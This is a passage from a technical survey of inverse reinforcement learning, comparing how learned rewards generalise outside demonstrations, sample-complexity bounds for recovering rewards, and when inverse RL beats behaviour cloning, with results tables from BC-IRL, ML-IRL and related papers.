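Szot and colleagues tested whether learned rewards work in states the demonstrations don't cover. In their simplest task, a point has to move to the centre of a square. The learner receives four demonstrations, one from each corner, and fits a neural network that gives each position a reward. The rewards from standard maximum-entropy methods form an X-shaped ridge along the four demonstrated paths and are uniformly low everywhere else. The *BC-IRL* reward is shaped like an upside-down bowl, rising towards the centre from every direction.

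The researchers then froze each reward and trained a new policy from scratch, first from the original starting positions and then from new ones that didn't overlap with them. The table gives the average squared distance from the goal at the end of an episode, with the standard error over three training runs:

| Method | Original starting positions | New starting positions |
|---|---|---|
| *BC-IRL* | 0.03 ± 0.00 | 0.04 ± 0.01 |
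| Exact maximum entropy | 0.30 ± 0.40 | 0.36 ± 0.62 |
| AIRL | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.53 ± 0.78 |
| f-IRL | 0.08 ± 0.03 | 1.04 ± 0.15 |
| Guided cost learning | 2.07 ± 0.09 | 1.60 ± 0.08 |

f-IRL, which fits the reward by matching the distribution of visited states, gives the clearest case of a reward that works only near the demonstrations. AIRL also got worse on average, but its standard error is larger than its mean. Exact maximum entropy, which computes its objective on a fine grid instead of from samples, was hardly better from the original positions than from the new ones. Guided cost learning, an earlier sampling method, failed from both sets of positions. New states cannot be the main reason for the results of exact maximum entropy and guided cost learning.

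AIRL's reward also peaked close to the goal, because all four arms of the X meet there. With 15 million training steps instead of 5 million, the new policy came within 0.08 of the goal. The low, flat regions between the arms had only slowed training, by giving the policy no sign of which way to go.

*BC-IRL* avoids the flat regions even though it compares the policy's actions with the expert's only in recorded states, none of which lie in those regions. It does so because it evaluates the reward by how much the policy improves after a single training step. While the policy is still poor, it visits many states that the expert doesn't, and a reward that guides it from those states leads to better actions sooner. The method therefore favours rewards that rise gradually towards the expert's states over rewards that are high only close to them. If the inner problem were solved completely each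 time, two rewards with the same best policy would have the same outer loss, and this preference would disappear.

A reward that rises smoothly towards the goal happens to be correct in an empty square. In the side room it would lead the robot through the dangerous square, because none of the demonstrations show that the reward should drop there. Szot and colleagues also tested a version with an obstacle, using 100 demonstrations that showed how to get round it. From new starting positions, *BC-IRL* scored 0.79 ± 0.65, exact maximum entropy scored 0.83 ± 0.01, and AIRL scored 1.42. The paper counts this as the same finding, although *BC-IRL* and exact maximum entropy are practically tied.

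The larger test used a simulated robot arm with seven joints, which had to bring its hand within 10 centimetres of a goal. The 100 demonstrations had goals inside a cube with sides of 0.2 metres, and the test goals came from larger cubes. The table gives success rates for new policies trained on each learned reward, and for policies that were carried over without further training:

| Side of test cube | Share of its volume in the demonstrated cube | *BC-IRL* reward | AIRL reward | Behaviour cloning policy | GAIL policy |
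|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 51% | 100% | 96% | 86% | 88% |
| 0.40 m | 12.5% | 100% | 94% | 56% | 58% |
| 0.55 m | 5% | 76% | 34% | 35% | 37% |

AIRL's reward generalised well in the middle row, which weakens the claim that maximum-entropy rewards are useless outside the demonstrations. But in the largest cube it did no better than behaviour cloning. When the test excluded the demonstrated region, *BC-IRL* succeeded 78% of the time in the largest cube and AIRL again succeeded 34% of the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the carried-over policies, since the other methods were trained in the test setting.

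More demonstrations from the same small cube hardly changed the result. AIRL succeeded in the largest cube 42% of the time with five demonstrations and 38% with 100. The success rate of *BC-IRL* rose from 69% to 76%, well within its margin of error. The number of demonstrations is therefore a poor guide to coverage if they all come from the same place.

In another test, a three-fingered robot learned from a single demonstration. In new settings, *BC-IRL* ended about half as far from the goal as AIRL (0.006 against 0.012). It was also closer in the demonstrated setting (0.002 against 0.007), so the distance grew by about the same amount for both methods. The result is therefore weak evidence that *BC-IRL*'s reward generalises better.

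### Poor optimisation as a rival explanation

A reward can also fail to train a new policy when the goals and starting positions are familiar. Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) found in *EvIL* that rewards from modern inverse reinforcement learning methods often produce policies much weaker than the expert, even in the environment where the demonstrations were collected. They attribute this to the shortcut of taking a few policy steps per reward step, which never tests whether the final reward can train a policy from scratch. The finding is consistent with the *BC-IRL* test, where two methods scored poorly from the original starting positions, and with the retraining test by Diwan and colleagues, where AIRL collapsed.

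Sapora and colleagues largely fixed the problem without collecting more demonstrations by averaging several reward networks, using a more stable loss, and resetting the policy at random during training. They also addressed the slow learning that the flat regions cause. Potential shaping doesn't change the value of the usual objectives, so optimizing them doesn't favor rewards that are easy to learn from. *EvIL* therefore adds a shaping term and adjusts it by trial and error, keeping the variants that make a new policy learn fastest.

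Optimisation and coverage are hard to separate here. A policy that starts from scratch performs badly at first and reaches states that neither the expert nor a nearly finished learner visits. Policy resets probably help because they return the learner to those states while the reward can still adapt. The standard remedy for slow learning is to use an estimate of the best policy's value in each state as the potential. According to Sapora and colleagues, this works less well than their method, probably because the estimate is accurate only in states that a good policy visits.

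So the *BC-IRL* experiments partly measured a defect in the algorithms, which better training can fix using the same demonstrations. In all of those tasks, the expert had shown how to reach a goal, and the reward had to guide the agent there from new places or to nearby goals. The dangerous square is a different problem because the expert never encountered it, and neither ensembles nor resets provide any evidence about it.

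### Can good features fill the gap?

The strongest reason for optimism is that unvisited states can share features with visited ones. If the reward depends only on a few known features, and the demonstrations show how the expert values each of them, the learner can work out the reward of a state the expert never visited.

Suppose that the reward depends only on whether a square has carpet or tiles. The expert spends 60% of its discounted time on carpet and 40% on tiles, and a robot in the side room spends 30% on carpet and 70% on tiles. The ordinary coverage coefficient is infinite, because the two never share a square. Jiang and Xie give a version for features,

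max over u of (uᵀ Σ_π u) / (uᵀ Σ_E u),

where u is any direction in feature space and Σ is the average of φφᵀ over the visits of the robot or the expert. With one feature for carpet and one for tiles, this is the larger of 0.3/0.6 and 0.7/0.4, which is 1.75. If the learned reward has a certain mean squared error in the corridor, the error in the room is at most 1.75 times as large. A still weaker condition is enough for estimating the robot's total reward, because only its average features matter then. That coefficient is about 1.4.

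If we add a feature for holes in the floor, the coefficient is infinite again. The corridor has no holes and the robot spends 1% of its time on one, so the ratio in that direction is 0.01/0. At the other extreme, if every state-action pair has its own feature, feature coverage means covering every pair. Features help only to the extent that they represent unvisited states as similar to visited ones, and the designer decides which states are similar.

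Because demonstrations, unlike Jiang and Xie's data, don't include rewards, the features must differ between the options the expert had, as well as along the route it took. If the corridor is a single row of carpeted and tiled squares, the expert has to cross all of them and never shows which kind it prefers. For the same reason, demonstrations can provide some evidence about a feature the expert avoided. The expert in the earlier grid world never stepped in the mud, but an equally short route led through it, so a learner can infer that mud is no better than ordinary ground.

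The chosen features can also be too narrow. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, the only linear reward compatible with an expert is zero everywhere. For example, the only feature might be 1 for carpet and 0 for tiles. The expert chooses carpet over tiles in one place and tiles over carpet in another, perhaps because the second carpet was wet. Only a weight of zero makes both choices optimal, so the learner infers that the expert has no preferences. Adding a feature for wetness solves this, but the demonstrations then have to cover wetness as well.

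Known features make imitation more tractable. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove guarantees for linear rewards even when the states are continuous. But Lazzati and colleagues show that, even with known features, the number of expert samples needed to find all the compatible rewards grows in proportion to the number of states.

The learner would need a feature for holes, and evidence of how the expert treats them, to judge the side room well. If the designer includes the feature but the corridor has no holes, only the starting value or the penalty on large weights determines its weight. If the designer leaves the feature out, a hole in a tiled floor gets the same reward as any other tile, and the learned reward still fits the demonstrations perfectly.

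## How many demonstrations are needed as the state space grows?

Even when demonstrations do reach the relevant states, a large problem has so many states that the learner may need a great many demonstrations.

The number of demonstrations needed depends on what the learner has to recover. Finding every reward that fits the expert can require data from nearly every state. If the learner only has to check a proposed reward or estimate a few dozen weights, the number of demonstrations need not depend on the number of states. But these easier tasks allow large errors in states the expert rarely or never visits.

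### Finding every compatible reward

Lazzati and colleagues proved in 2024 that the expert data needed to estimate the whole feasible reward set must grow at least in proportion to the number of states, S. This holds even when the expert never randomises and the learner can see what the expert does in any state it picks, without waiting for the expert to reach it. They proved the result for linear Markov decision processes, in which both the reward and the transition probabilities are linear in d known features. In ordinary reinforcement learning, this structure makes the amount of data needed depend on d instead of S.

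The proof needs only one feature and one decision per run. In a building with S rooms, each run starts in a random room and ends when the expert leaves by either a carpeted exit or a tiled one. The feature is 1 for carpet and 0 for tiles, and its weight θ lies between −1 and 1. If the expert takes the carpeted exit in every room, every weight from 0 to 1 fits. If it takes the tiled exit in one room and the carpeted exit in the rest, only θ = 0 fits, because the tiled choice requires θ ≤ 0 and the carpeted choices require θ ≥ 0. A learner that has checked all the rooms but one, and found carpet each time, still can't determine whether the correct set is the whole interval from 0 to 1 or only 0.

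Checking a random 90% of the rooms would miss a single odd one 10% of the time. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025), an extended version of the earlier work, shows that a learner needs at least S queries to meet every level of accuracy and confidence. The bound also holds for any broader class of problems that includes the linear ones, so weakening the assumptions can't lower it.

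Assuming that similar states have similar features doesn't help either, because in this example the features are already identical in every room. The learner still has no link between the expert's choices in different rooms. Lazzati and colleagues show that it gets one from the stronger assumption that the features of the expert's chosen action change only gradually from one state to the next. This rules out isolated odd rooms, so the learner needs one query per neighbourhood instead of one per state. If the states fill a square with sides of length 1, and each query settles a patch with sides of 0.2, then 25 queries are enough. With ten state variables instead of two, the learner needs 5¹⁰ queries, or nearly ten million.

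The dependence on S disappears if the learner already knows the expert's policy and which states it visits, perhaps because the expert is a program whose code is available. The learner then needs no demonstrations, only trial runs to learn the dynamics. About T⁵d²/ε² runs are enough, ignoring constants and logarithms, where T is the number of steps in a run and ε is the permitted error. So the growth with S comes from having to discover the policy state by state. Even when the policy is known, no program could list the infinitely many rewards in the set. Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, call the difficulty of learning the whole set a key finding of this literature, and instead look for a single cost function close to a prior guess.

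The lower bound is correct, but it matters less in practice than it may seem. Suppose the learner overlooks the odd room and settles on θ = 1. Under that reward, the expert's choice is worse than the best one by 1 in a single room, so its average loss over all S rooms is 1/S, or one billionth if there are a billion rooms. The learner has still failed completely by the theorem's standard, because a reward is feasible only if the expert's choice is optimal in every room, and a single exception rules out every weight except zero.

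In the 2025 extension to imperfect experts, the set contains every reward under which the expert's loss stays within a declared bound. The theorem again requires S queries, but the sets to be distinguished can differ very little. With a bound of 0.1 and 1,000 rooms, the weights from −0.1 to 1 fit if the expert always chooses carpet, and the weights from about −0.1001 to 1 fit if it makes one exception. A learner that only has to be accurate to two decimal places doesn't need to tell these sets apart, so for imperfect experts this example doesn't rule out reaching a fixed accuracy with far fewer queries.

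### Checking whether a reward is compatible

Lazzati and colleagues replace the all-or-nothing test with a graded one, which they call reward compatibility. In their example, the expert can eat a muffin, a cake or a bad vegetable soup, and it always eats the muffin. The table gives the true reward and three candidates:

| Reward | Muffin | Cake | Soup | Expert's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.99 | −1 | 0 |
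| Cake slightly better than muffin, soup bad | 0.99 | 1 | −1 | 0.01 |
| Only soup is good | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Soup slightly better than muffin, cake bad | 0.99 | −1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The feasible set excludes all three candidates, because none of them makes the muffin the best choice. The last column measures how badly each one fails. For a reward r it is

shortfall(r) = J*(r) − J_E(r),

where J*(r) is the best return any policy can achieve under r and J_E(r) is the expert's return under r. The learner accepts a reward if its shortfall is below a chosen threshold. A threshold of zero gives back the feasible set, and a threshold of 0.1 would accept the reward that puts cake slightly ahead of the muffin.

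It would also accept the reward that puts soup slightly ahead, which has the same shortfall. An agent trained on the cake reward would eat cake and get a true reward of 0.99, while one trained on the soup reward would eat soup and get −1. The demonstrations can't separate these two rewards, because they only show that the expert prefers the muffin to both alternatives. Lazzati and colleagues acknowledge that their measure has the same limits as the feasible set here, and that overcoming those limits requires other information, such as the expert's stated preferences. In the building with the corridor, the rewards with and without the dangerous square and a constant reward all have a shortfall of exactly zero.

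CATY-IRL, the algorithm built on this idea, estimates the two parts of the shortfall separately. It first explores the environment without a reward, trying policies until it has enough data to estimate the best return for any reward proposed later. Given a reward, it estimates J* from the exploration data and J_E by averaging the expert's total reward over the recorded trajectories. It then subtracts J_E from J* and compares the difference with the threshold.

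Only J_E requires demonstrations. For a single reward chosen in advance, J_E is an ordinary average, so about T²/ε² trajectories are enough to estimate it, regardless of the number of states. This guarantee doesn't cover a reward fitted to the same demonstrations, because the fit may reflect chance features of the sample. The learner then needs an estimate that is accurate for every reward in the class at once.

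With linear rewards, this is still manageable. The expert's return is the sum, over time steps, of the reward weights times the expert's average features at that step. The learner therefore has to estimate only dT averages, and Lazzati and colleagues show that on the order of dT³/ε² trajectories are enough. If the reward can be any function of state and action, the learner needs to know how often the expert visits each state-action pair. The bound then becomes SAT³/ε², where S is the number of states and A is the number of actions, so it again grows with the state space.

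With enough data, every estimated shortfall is within ε of the true one with high probability. A threshold of ε then accepts every reward in the feasible set and rejects any whose true shortfall exceeds 2ε. The 2025 version gives the same bounds for an imperfect expert whose shortfall lies in a known range. It measures how far the expert's shortfall under the proposed reward falls outside that range.

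For some problems, CATY-IRL moves the dependence on S from the demonstrations to the exploration phase. With linear rewards but no special structure in the dynamics, the exploration bound is about S²AT³/ε² trial runs, which is impractical for a billion states. If the dynamics are also linear in the features, the bound falls to about T⁵d²/ε². Trial runs in a simulator are usually much easier to collect than demonstrations by a person, so using more trial runs to reduce the number of demonstrations can still be worthwhile. But Lazzati and colleagues consider linear dynamics too strong an assumption for many real applications, and they did not test the algorithm in experiments.

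### Estimating the weights of a linear reward

To train a policy, the learner must choose one reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study how accurately the learner can estimate the d weights of a linear reward by minimising the min-max loss over n demonstrations. They compare the fitted weights θ̂ with θ*, the weights that unlimited data would give. θ* is the expert's own weights if the expert is soft-optimal for some reward in the class and different weights always lead to different behaviour; otherwise, it is only the best fit.

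Finite data affect this loss in a simple way. The demonstrations enter it only through the expert's average feature totals, so an error Δ in those averages adds a linear term to the loss. If we picture the loss as a bowl, sampling error tilts the bowl, and the lowest point moves by roughly

θ̂ − θ* ≈ M⁻¹Δ,

where M is the matrix of second derivatives at θ*, which measures how steeply the bowl curves. A small tilt hardly moves the lowest point of a steep bowl, but it can move the lowest point of a shallow one a long way.

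The theorem turns this picture into a guarantee. With high probability,

(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ M (θ̂ − θ*) is at most of order d*/n,

ignoring logarithms and a further term that shrinks like 1/n². The effective dimension d* equals λd if the dynamics are deterministic and the expert is soft-optimal for a reward in the class, where λ is the size of the entropy bonus. The number of states does not appear, and the states may even be continuous. Earlier guarantees for recovering the weights required the data to cover all states uniformly, and this one doesn't. In the deterministic case, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that no method can improve on the order λd/n.

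Earlier bounds on how well the fitted reward explains the expert's behaviour shrank only as 1/√n, which is why the paper calls its rates fast. But the theorem bounds a squared error, so the weights themselves approach θ* at a rate of 1/√n. Halving the error in a weight therefore takes four times as many demonstrations.

### The curvature condition

The theorem assumes that M is positive in every direction. In the example with one state and two actions, the estimate of θ becomes less accurate as M approaches zero. With λ = 1, M is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the learner chooses action A. If the expert chooses A 80% of the time, M is 0.16, and after 100,000 recorded choices the estimate of θ is typically off by about 0.008. If the expert chooses A 99.9% of the time, M is about 0.001, and the typical error is 0.1. The theorem's weighted error is about 1/n in both cases because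 it multiplies the squared error by M, and the smaller M offsets the larger error.

With more than one decision, the curvature for a feature is 1/λ times the variance, under the learner's own policy, of a total added up over a run. For each action the learner takes, the total includes how much more of the feature it can expect to collect, now and later, than it would on average from that state. The curvature is large if the learner's choices often change how much of the feature it collects.

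Suppose one feature marks holes in the floor, and the fitted policy steps into a hole once in a million runs. With λ = 1, the curvature for that feature is about 10⁻⁶, and estimating its weight to within 0.1 takes about 100 million demonstrations. The theorem also applies only above a minimum number of demonstrations, which is inversely proportional to the smallest curvature. Here that minimum is at least on the order of a million.

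A soft-optimal policy gives every action a positive probability, so the curvature is exactly zero only in directions that cannot affect behaviour. Potential shaping is one of these if the features can express it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the zero-curvature directions are the same for all weights, and that the analysis can leave them out. The weight for holes isn't one of them, because the policy occasionally steps into a hole. The curvature condition can therefore hold even when no realistic number of demonstrations would determine the weight. Dropping the requirement to cover every state helps with features that appear along the usual routes, but does little for a feature that almost never affects where the learner goes.

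Random dynamics also make the problem harder. If the robot's wheels slip, the expert's feature totals vary from run to run for reasons unrelated to its choices. This variation increases the error Δ without making the bowl steeper, so d* can be larger than λd.

### Estimating a reward for every state and action

A short list of features may leave out something the expert cares about. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* therefore estimates a reward for every state and action, without requiring the reward to be linear. Many such rewards fit a soft-optimal expert equally well, so the paper targets the one with the smallest mean square over the states and actions the expert visits.

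The method first estimates the expert's policy by penalised maximum likelihood, a form of behaviour cloning. It then starts from the reward λ log π(a|s) and adds the potential shaping that minimises the mean square of the result. This second step is an orthogonal projection, which never increases the distance between two points, so errors in the logarithm of the policy don't grow when the method turns them into errors in the reward.

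The amount of data needed depends on how complicated the policy is. If the expert's policy belongs to a class with D parameters, the mean squared error of the reward is roughly of order λ²Dτ/N, where N is the number of steps in one long recording and τ is the mixing time, roughly the number of steps before the expert's position stops depending on where it was. The number of states again does not appear in the formula.

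If the learner can assume only that the expert's Q function varies smoothly, the squared error falls like N^(−2b/(2b+k)), where N is the number of demonstrated steps, k is the number of state variables, and b measures the smoothness. With b = 2, reducing the squared error tenfold takes about 32 times as many steps for two state variables and a million times as many for twenty. A lower bound with the same exponent, for a closely related family of rewards, shows that a better algorithm would not remove this dependence on k.

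Computing the reward also requires the dynamics and the expert's long-run visit frequencies. When these are unknown, the paper approximates the dynamics with a limited number of basis functions. The error bound for this approximation is proportional to the number of basis functions raised to the power −b/k, where k is the number of state variables. With b = 2 and k = 20, reducing the bound tenfold would take ten billion times as many basis functions.

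All of these guarantees average the error over the expert's visits. Suppose the expert spends one step in a million on the dangerous square, and the learner gives that square a reward of −1 instead of −100. This mistake adds 99²/1,000,000, or about 0.01, to the mean squared error, and it would add nothing if the expert never visited the square.

### Comparing the requirements

The table compares the results for a thousand and a billion states. It uses d = 50 features, runs of T = 10 steps, A = 4 actions and λ = 1. The permitted error in a shortfall is ε = 1, on returns that range from −10 to 10, and the permitted squared error in the last two rows is 0.01. For the least-squares reward, the policy has D = 50 parameters and the mixing time is 10 steps. The figures omit constants and logarithms.

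| What the learner recovers | Main assumptions | Expert data | 10³ states | 10⁹ states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every compatible linear reward | Deterministic expert, linear dynamics, free choice of where to query | At least S queries | 1,000 | 1 billion |
| Every compatible linear reward, with the expert's policy known | Linear dynamics, exploration allowed | None | 0 | 0 |
| Whether one reward, chosen in advance, is compatible | Exploration allowed | T²/ε² trajectories | 100 | 100 |
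| Whether any given linear reward is compatible | Exploration allowed | dT³/ε² trajectories | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Whether any given reward is compatible | Finite states, exploration allowed | SAT³/ε² trajectories | 4 million | 4 trillion |
| The weights of a linear reward | Soft-optimal expert, deterministic dynamics, positive curvature | λd/(weighted squared error) trajectories | 5,000 | 5,000 |
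| The least-squares reward | Soft-optimal expert whose policy is in the D-parameter class | λ²Dτ/(squared error) recorded steps | 50,000 | 50,000 |

The rows omit constants and use different units, so only the change along a row is meaningful. The first row is a lower bound, while the others give sufficient amounts. Asking the expert what it does in every state, as earlier algorithms for deterministic experts do, is practical with a thousand states but not with a billion.

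The rows for linear rewards stay constant only because d stays at 50. If a larger building needs more features, d grows too. With a separate feature for every state-action pair, d equals SA, and the requirement for linear rewards matches the one for arbitrary rewards. The Google Maps system came close to this, since its most accurate reward models included a separate parameter for every edge of the road graph.

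## Does inverse reinforcement learning need fewer demonstrations than direct imitation?

A learner that only has to act like the expert can skip inferring the reward and use behaviour cloning. Inverse reinforcement learning can need fewer demonstrations than cloning, but mainly when the reward is simpler than the policy and the learner can easily practise in the environment. The usual argument for this saving is that a cloned policy can go badly wrong after a single mistake, but recent theory shows that cloning works better on long tasks than researchers had thought.

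### Compounding error

A cloned policy learns what to do in the states the expert visited. One mistake may take it to a state that appears in no demonstration, where it is likely to make another. This is called compounding error.

The classical bound on a cloned policy's expected extra loss, relative to the expert, grows with the square of the run's length. Suppose a run has T steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1, and the cloned policy disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states the expert visits. Until its first mistake, the policy is in states the expert could have reached, so the chance of any mistake during the run is at most Tε. After the first mistake, the policy may incur the full loss at each of at most T remaining steps. The expected extra loss is therefore at most T × Tε = T²ε.

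For example, a robot has to follow a raised walkway and receives a penalty of 1 for each step it spends off it. The expert never leaves the walkway. The cloned policy steps off with probability 0.001 per step and never gets back on. It spends an average of 4.9 steps on the ground on a 100-step walkway and 368 on a 1,000-step walkway, which is 75 times as many for a task ten times as long. A robot that climbed straight back after each slip would average only 0.1 steps on the ground on the shorter walkway and 1 on the longer one.

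In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) found that direct imitation failed in two video games when the player reached situations the demonstrations did not cover. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game whose track floats in space, they trained a linear controller on a person's steering. Adding more of the person's laps did not reduce the number of falls per lap, because the laps were all similar and none showed how to recover. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the imitating player often got stuck against one.

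### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the remedy proposed by Ross and colleagues, collects expert data in the states the learner reaches. It first clones the expert's policy and runs the cloned policy. The expert then labels each state in that run with the action it would have taken. DAgger adds these labels to the dataset, trains a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeats the process.

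The guarantee depends on u, the most that a single mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the learner disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states the learner itself visits, the total extra cost is at most uTε. The proof replaces the learner with the expert one step at a time, starting from the end of the run. Each replacement changes the expected cost by at most u times the chance that the two disagree at that step. On the walkway, u is about 1 if the expert can climb straight back, but it can be as large as T if the ground is a pit, which makes the bound quadratic in T again.

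After 15 rounds of one lap each, DAgger's kart never fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., DAgger's player covered about 3,000 units of distance per stage, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300. However, DAgger requires the expert to label states they did not choose, which may be impractical for a surgeon or a driver.

### Practising while matching the expert's visits

Inverse reinforcement learning doesn't need these extra labels if the learner can practise in the environment. The difference between the expert's total reward and the learner's is

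T × Σ r(s,a) [ d_E(s,a) − d_π(s,a) ],

where d_E and d_π are their occupancy measures, undiscounted in this case. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, and the two measures differ in how they spend a share m of their time, the learner loses at most T × m. The bound is linear in T because the learner's occupancy measure already includes everything that happens after a mistake.

On the 100-step walkway, the cloned robot spends 4.9% of its time on the ground, and the expert spends none. A robot that practises can detect this difference. Solving the outer problem lowers the reward for being on the ground, and solving the inner problem finds a way back to the walkway, even though no demonstration shows one. Once the difference is down to 0.1%, the robot loses at most 0.1 steps per run.

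But the learner has to estimate the expert's occupancy measure from the demonstrations. In *ROIL*, Doko, Yang and colleagues (2024) bound the loss for linear rewards by the error in the expert's estimated feature totals plus the remaining mismatch. If the expert's runs vary a lot, the error in an average over n runs can be of order T/√n, so the number of demonstrations needed to keep the loss below a fixed level grows with T². Matching occupancy measures removes the quadratic penalty on mistakes, but with simple averaging, the amount of data needed can still grow quadratically. If the runs are all similar, a single demonstration may be enough.

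### When cloning avoids the quadratic penalty

The classical argument makes cloning look worse than it is. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed cloning by maximum likelihood, which is the usual method in practice. They proved that, for a deterministic expert, its loss is at most of order

R log|Π| / n,

where R is the largest possible total reward, |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from, and n is the number of demonstrations. The older bound was T times larger. If each step can pay up to 1, then R = T, and a task twice as long needs twice as many demonstrations instead of four times as many.

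The proof compares whole runs instead of single steps. If the learner and the expert start in the same state and meet the same chance events, their runs are identical until they first disagree. The probability that they ever disagree is therefore the same whether we follow the expert's run or the learner's, so we can measure it from the expert's recordings without correcting for the unfamiliar states that come later. Maximum likelihood makes this probability at most of order log|Π|/n, and a run with a disagreement loses at most R.

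The older argument combines two worst cases that can't both happen. It allows the error per step to be as large as log|Π|/n, and then assumes that each mistake ruins a different run. But that many bad runs would have shown up in the demonstrations, and maximum likelihood would have ruled the policy out.

The result holds only if the expert's policy is among those the learner can choose and the learner uses the same parameters at every step, as most neural-network policies do. With a separate policy for each step, log|Π| grows with T and the dependence on T becomes quadratic again, which no offline method can avoid in tabular problems. The number of states can also matter, because log|Π| is S log A for the class of all deterministic policies on S states with A actions.

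The expert must also be deterministic. If its actions are random, the loss generally shrinks only as 1/√n. Foster and colleagues prove that some tasks then need a number of demonstrations that grows with T², even if the learner can question the expert. This matters for inverse reinforcement learning because a soft-optimal expert acts randomly. The penalty is smaller if the expert's random choices make little difference to its total reward.

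Foster and colleagues used behavior cloning to train policies for tasks of different lengths in a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. With rewards scaled so that the maximum total was the same for every length, longer tasks did not need more demonstrations, and performance in the Atari game improved slightly with length.

They also prove that even knowing the dynamics and questioning the expert doesn't always help. In one family of problems with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, every method's loss is at least of order T/n, so inverse reinforcement learning can't do better than cloning there. They note that other researchers have found a better dependence on T when the learner knows the dynamics or can practise, so an advantage exists in some problems but not all.

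### A simpler reward than policy

A learner can need fewer demonstrations if it chooses from a smaller set of policies. Fitting a reward by maximum likelihood restricts the set to policies that are soft-optimal for some reward in the learner's class. On the earlier grid of a thousand by a thousand squares, log|Π| for all deterministic policies is about 1.4 million. The set is far smaller when it includes only policies that are soft-optimal for a reward defined by three numbers.

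Until recently, the theory did not reflect this advantage. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that the earlier, slower guarantees for inverse reinforcement learning also depended quadratically on the horizon, although the learner has access to the environment and a cloning method doesn't. For linear rewards, they show that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the learner's and the expert's distributions over whole runs converges at a rate of 1/n to the smallest value the reward class allows. Cloning has the same rate, so any saving has to come from the reward having fewer parameters than the policy, and a neural-network reward may have just as many.

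A small class of rewards is also more likely to exclude the expert's policy, which more demonstrations can't correct.

### When the learner can't represent the expert's policy

Cloning has the same problem if its policy network is too small. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) study learners that can represent the expert's value function but perhaps not its policy. The value function gives the expected total reward for taking an action and then following the expert. It can be simpler than the policy because it doesn't depend on the expert's arbitrary choices between equally good actions.

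An offline learner can need many demonstrations even when the value function is simple. In one family of problems, each run has only two decisions, and the learner knows that one of two value functions is correct. Any offline method still provably needs a number of demonstrations proportional to the number of states divided by the permitted loss.

Suppose a robot enters a lobby with two doors. The left door leads straight to a reward of 1. The right door leads to two buttons, one that gives a reward of 1 and one that gives nothing. The expert knows which button gives the reward, so both doors are worth 1 to it, but it always goes left. The two candidate value functions both assign 1 to each door but differ on which button gives the reward. A robot that chooses at random between equally valuable actions goes right half the time. Because it has no evidence about the buttons, it then presses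 the wrong one half the time. On average it earns 0.25 less than the expert, however many demonstrations it has. Viano and colleagues prove the same lower limit on the loss for a broad class of methods that derive their policies from value functions.

Cloning would succeed in this lobby by always going left. But if there were thousands of lobbies, and the expert had an arbitrary favourite door in each, a cloning method would need demonstrations from nearly all of them. A learner that can query the expert needs only one query about the buttons. OVI, the algorithm that Viano and colleagues propose, queries the expert about states on the learner's own runs, and the number of queries depends on the number of candidate value functions rather than the number of states.

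The lower bound also no longer holds if the expert explores enough. If the expert sometimes goes through the right-hand door, the demonstrations show which button to press. Viano and colleagues prove that an existing offline method succeeds when the expert is optimal and the coverage coefficient is finite. They don't consider this condition easy to satisfy in practice, and a skilled expert often has little reason to visit the states in question.

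Another of their theorems shows that, in some two-step problems, even a learner given the true reward needs a number of runs in the environment or questions to the expert proportional to the number of states. The reward specifies which states are good but not which actions lead to them. A learner with the right reward may therefore need no demonstrations, but it may need a great deal of practice in a large state space.

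### One demonstration for a simulated robot

The most striking results in favour of inverse reinforcement learning come from tests with a single demonstration. In 2022, *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* compared its single-loop algorithm, ML-IRL, with other methods on five simulated robots. The table gives average total rewards over six training runs, using the version of ML-IRL whose reward depends on both state and action:

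| Robot | Behaviour cloning | GAIL | ML-IRL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 20 | 2,816 | 3,122 | 3,593 |
| Half-Cheetah | −2 | 3,302 | 4,087 | 5,098 |
| Walker | −14 | 1,113 | 4,505 | 5,344 |
| Ant | 760 | 1,154 | 4,984 | 5,926 |
| Humanoid | 78 | 3,016 | 5,241 | 5,351 |

ML-IRL reached between 80% and 98% of the expert's score, while cloning mostly failed. ML-IRL needed far fewer demonstrations, but it also had more information, because it practised in the simulator until it converged, while cloning used only the one recording. The comparison is fair for someone with a good simulator and few demonstrations, but we can infer little from it about tasks where practice is expensive or dangerous.

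Cloning does better in newer tests with more data. Viano and colleagues gave it ten demonstrations in four standard control tasks, including balancing a pole on a moving cart. When the learner's network was as large as the expert's, with 64 units in each of two layers, cloning and DAgger both did well in all four tasks. Both got worse as the researchers shrank the network to as few as two units per layer, while OVI still performed well at the smallest size. This fits the theory, since a smaller network is less likely to represent the expert's policy. It may also help explain DAgger's success in Super Tux Kart, where a linear controller probably could not reproduce a person's steering exactly.

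These tests show that the failures in the table are not typical of cloning. They don't overturn the 2022 results, because balancing a pole is much easier than making a humanoid walk, and the tests used ten demonstrations rather than one.

### Learning during an interaction

The learner's behaviour can also change what the expert does. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that opens doors for a person walking through a maze. The person can go only where the robot lets them, so each door it opens affects what it can learn about their destination.

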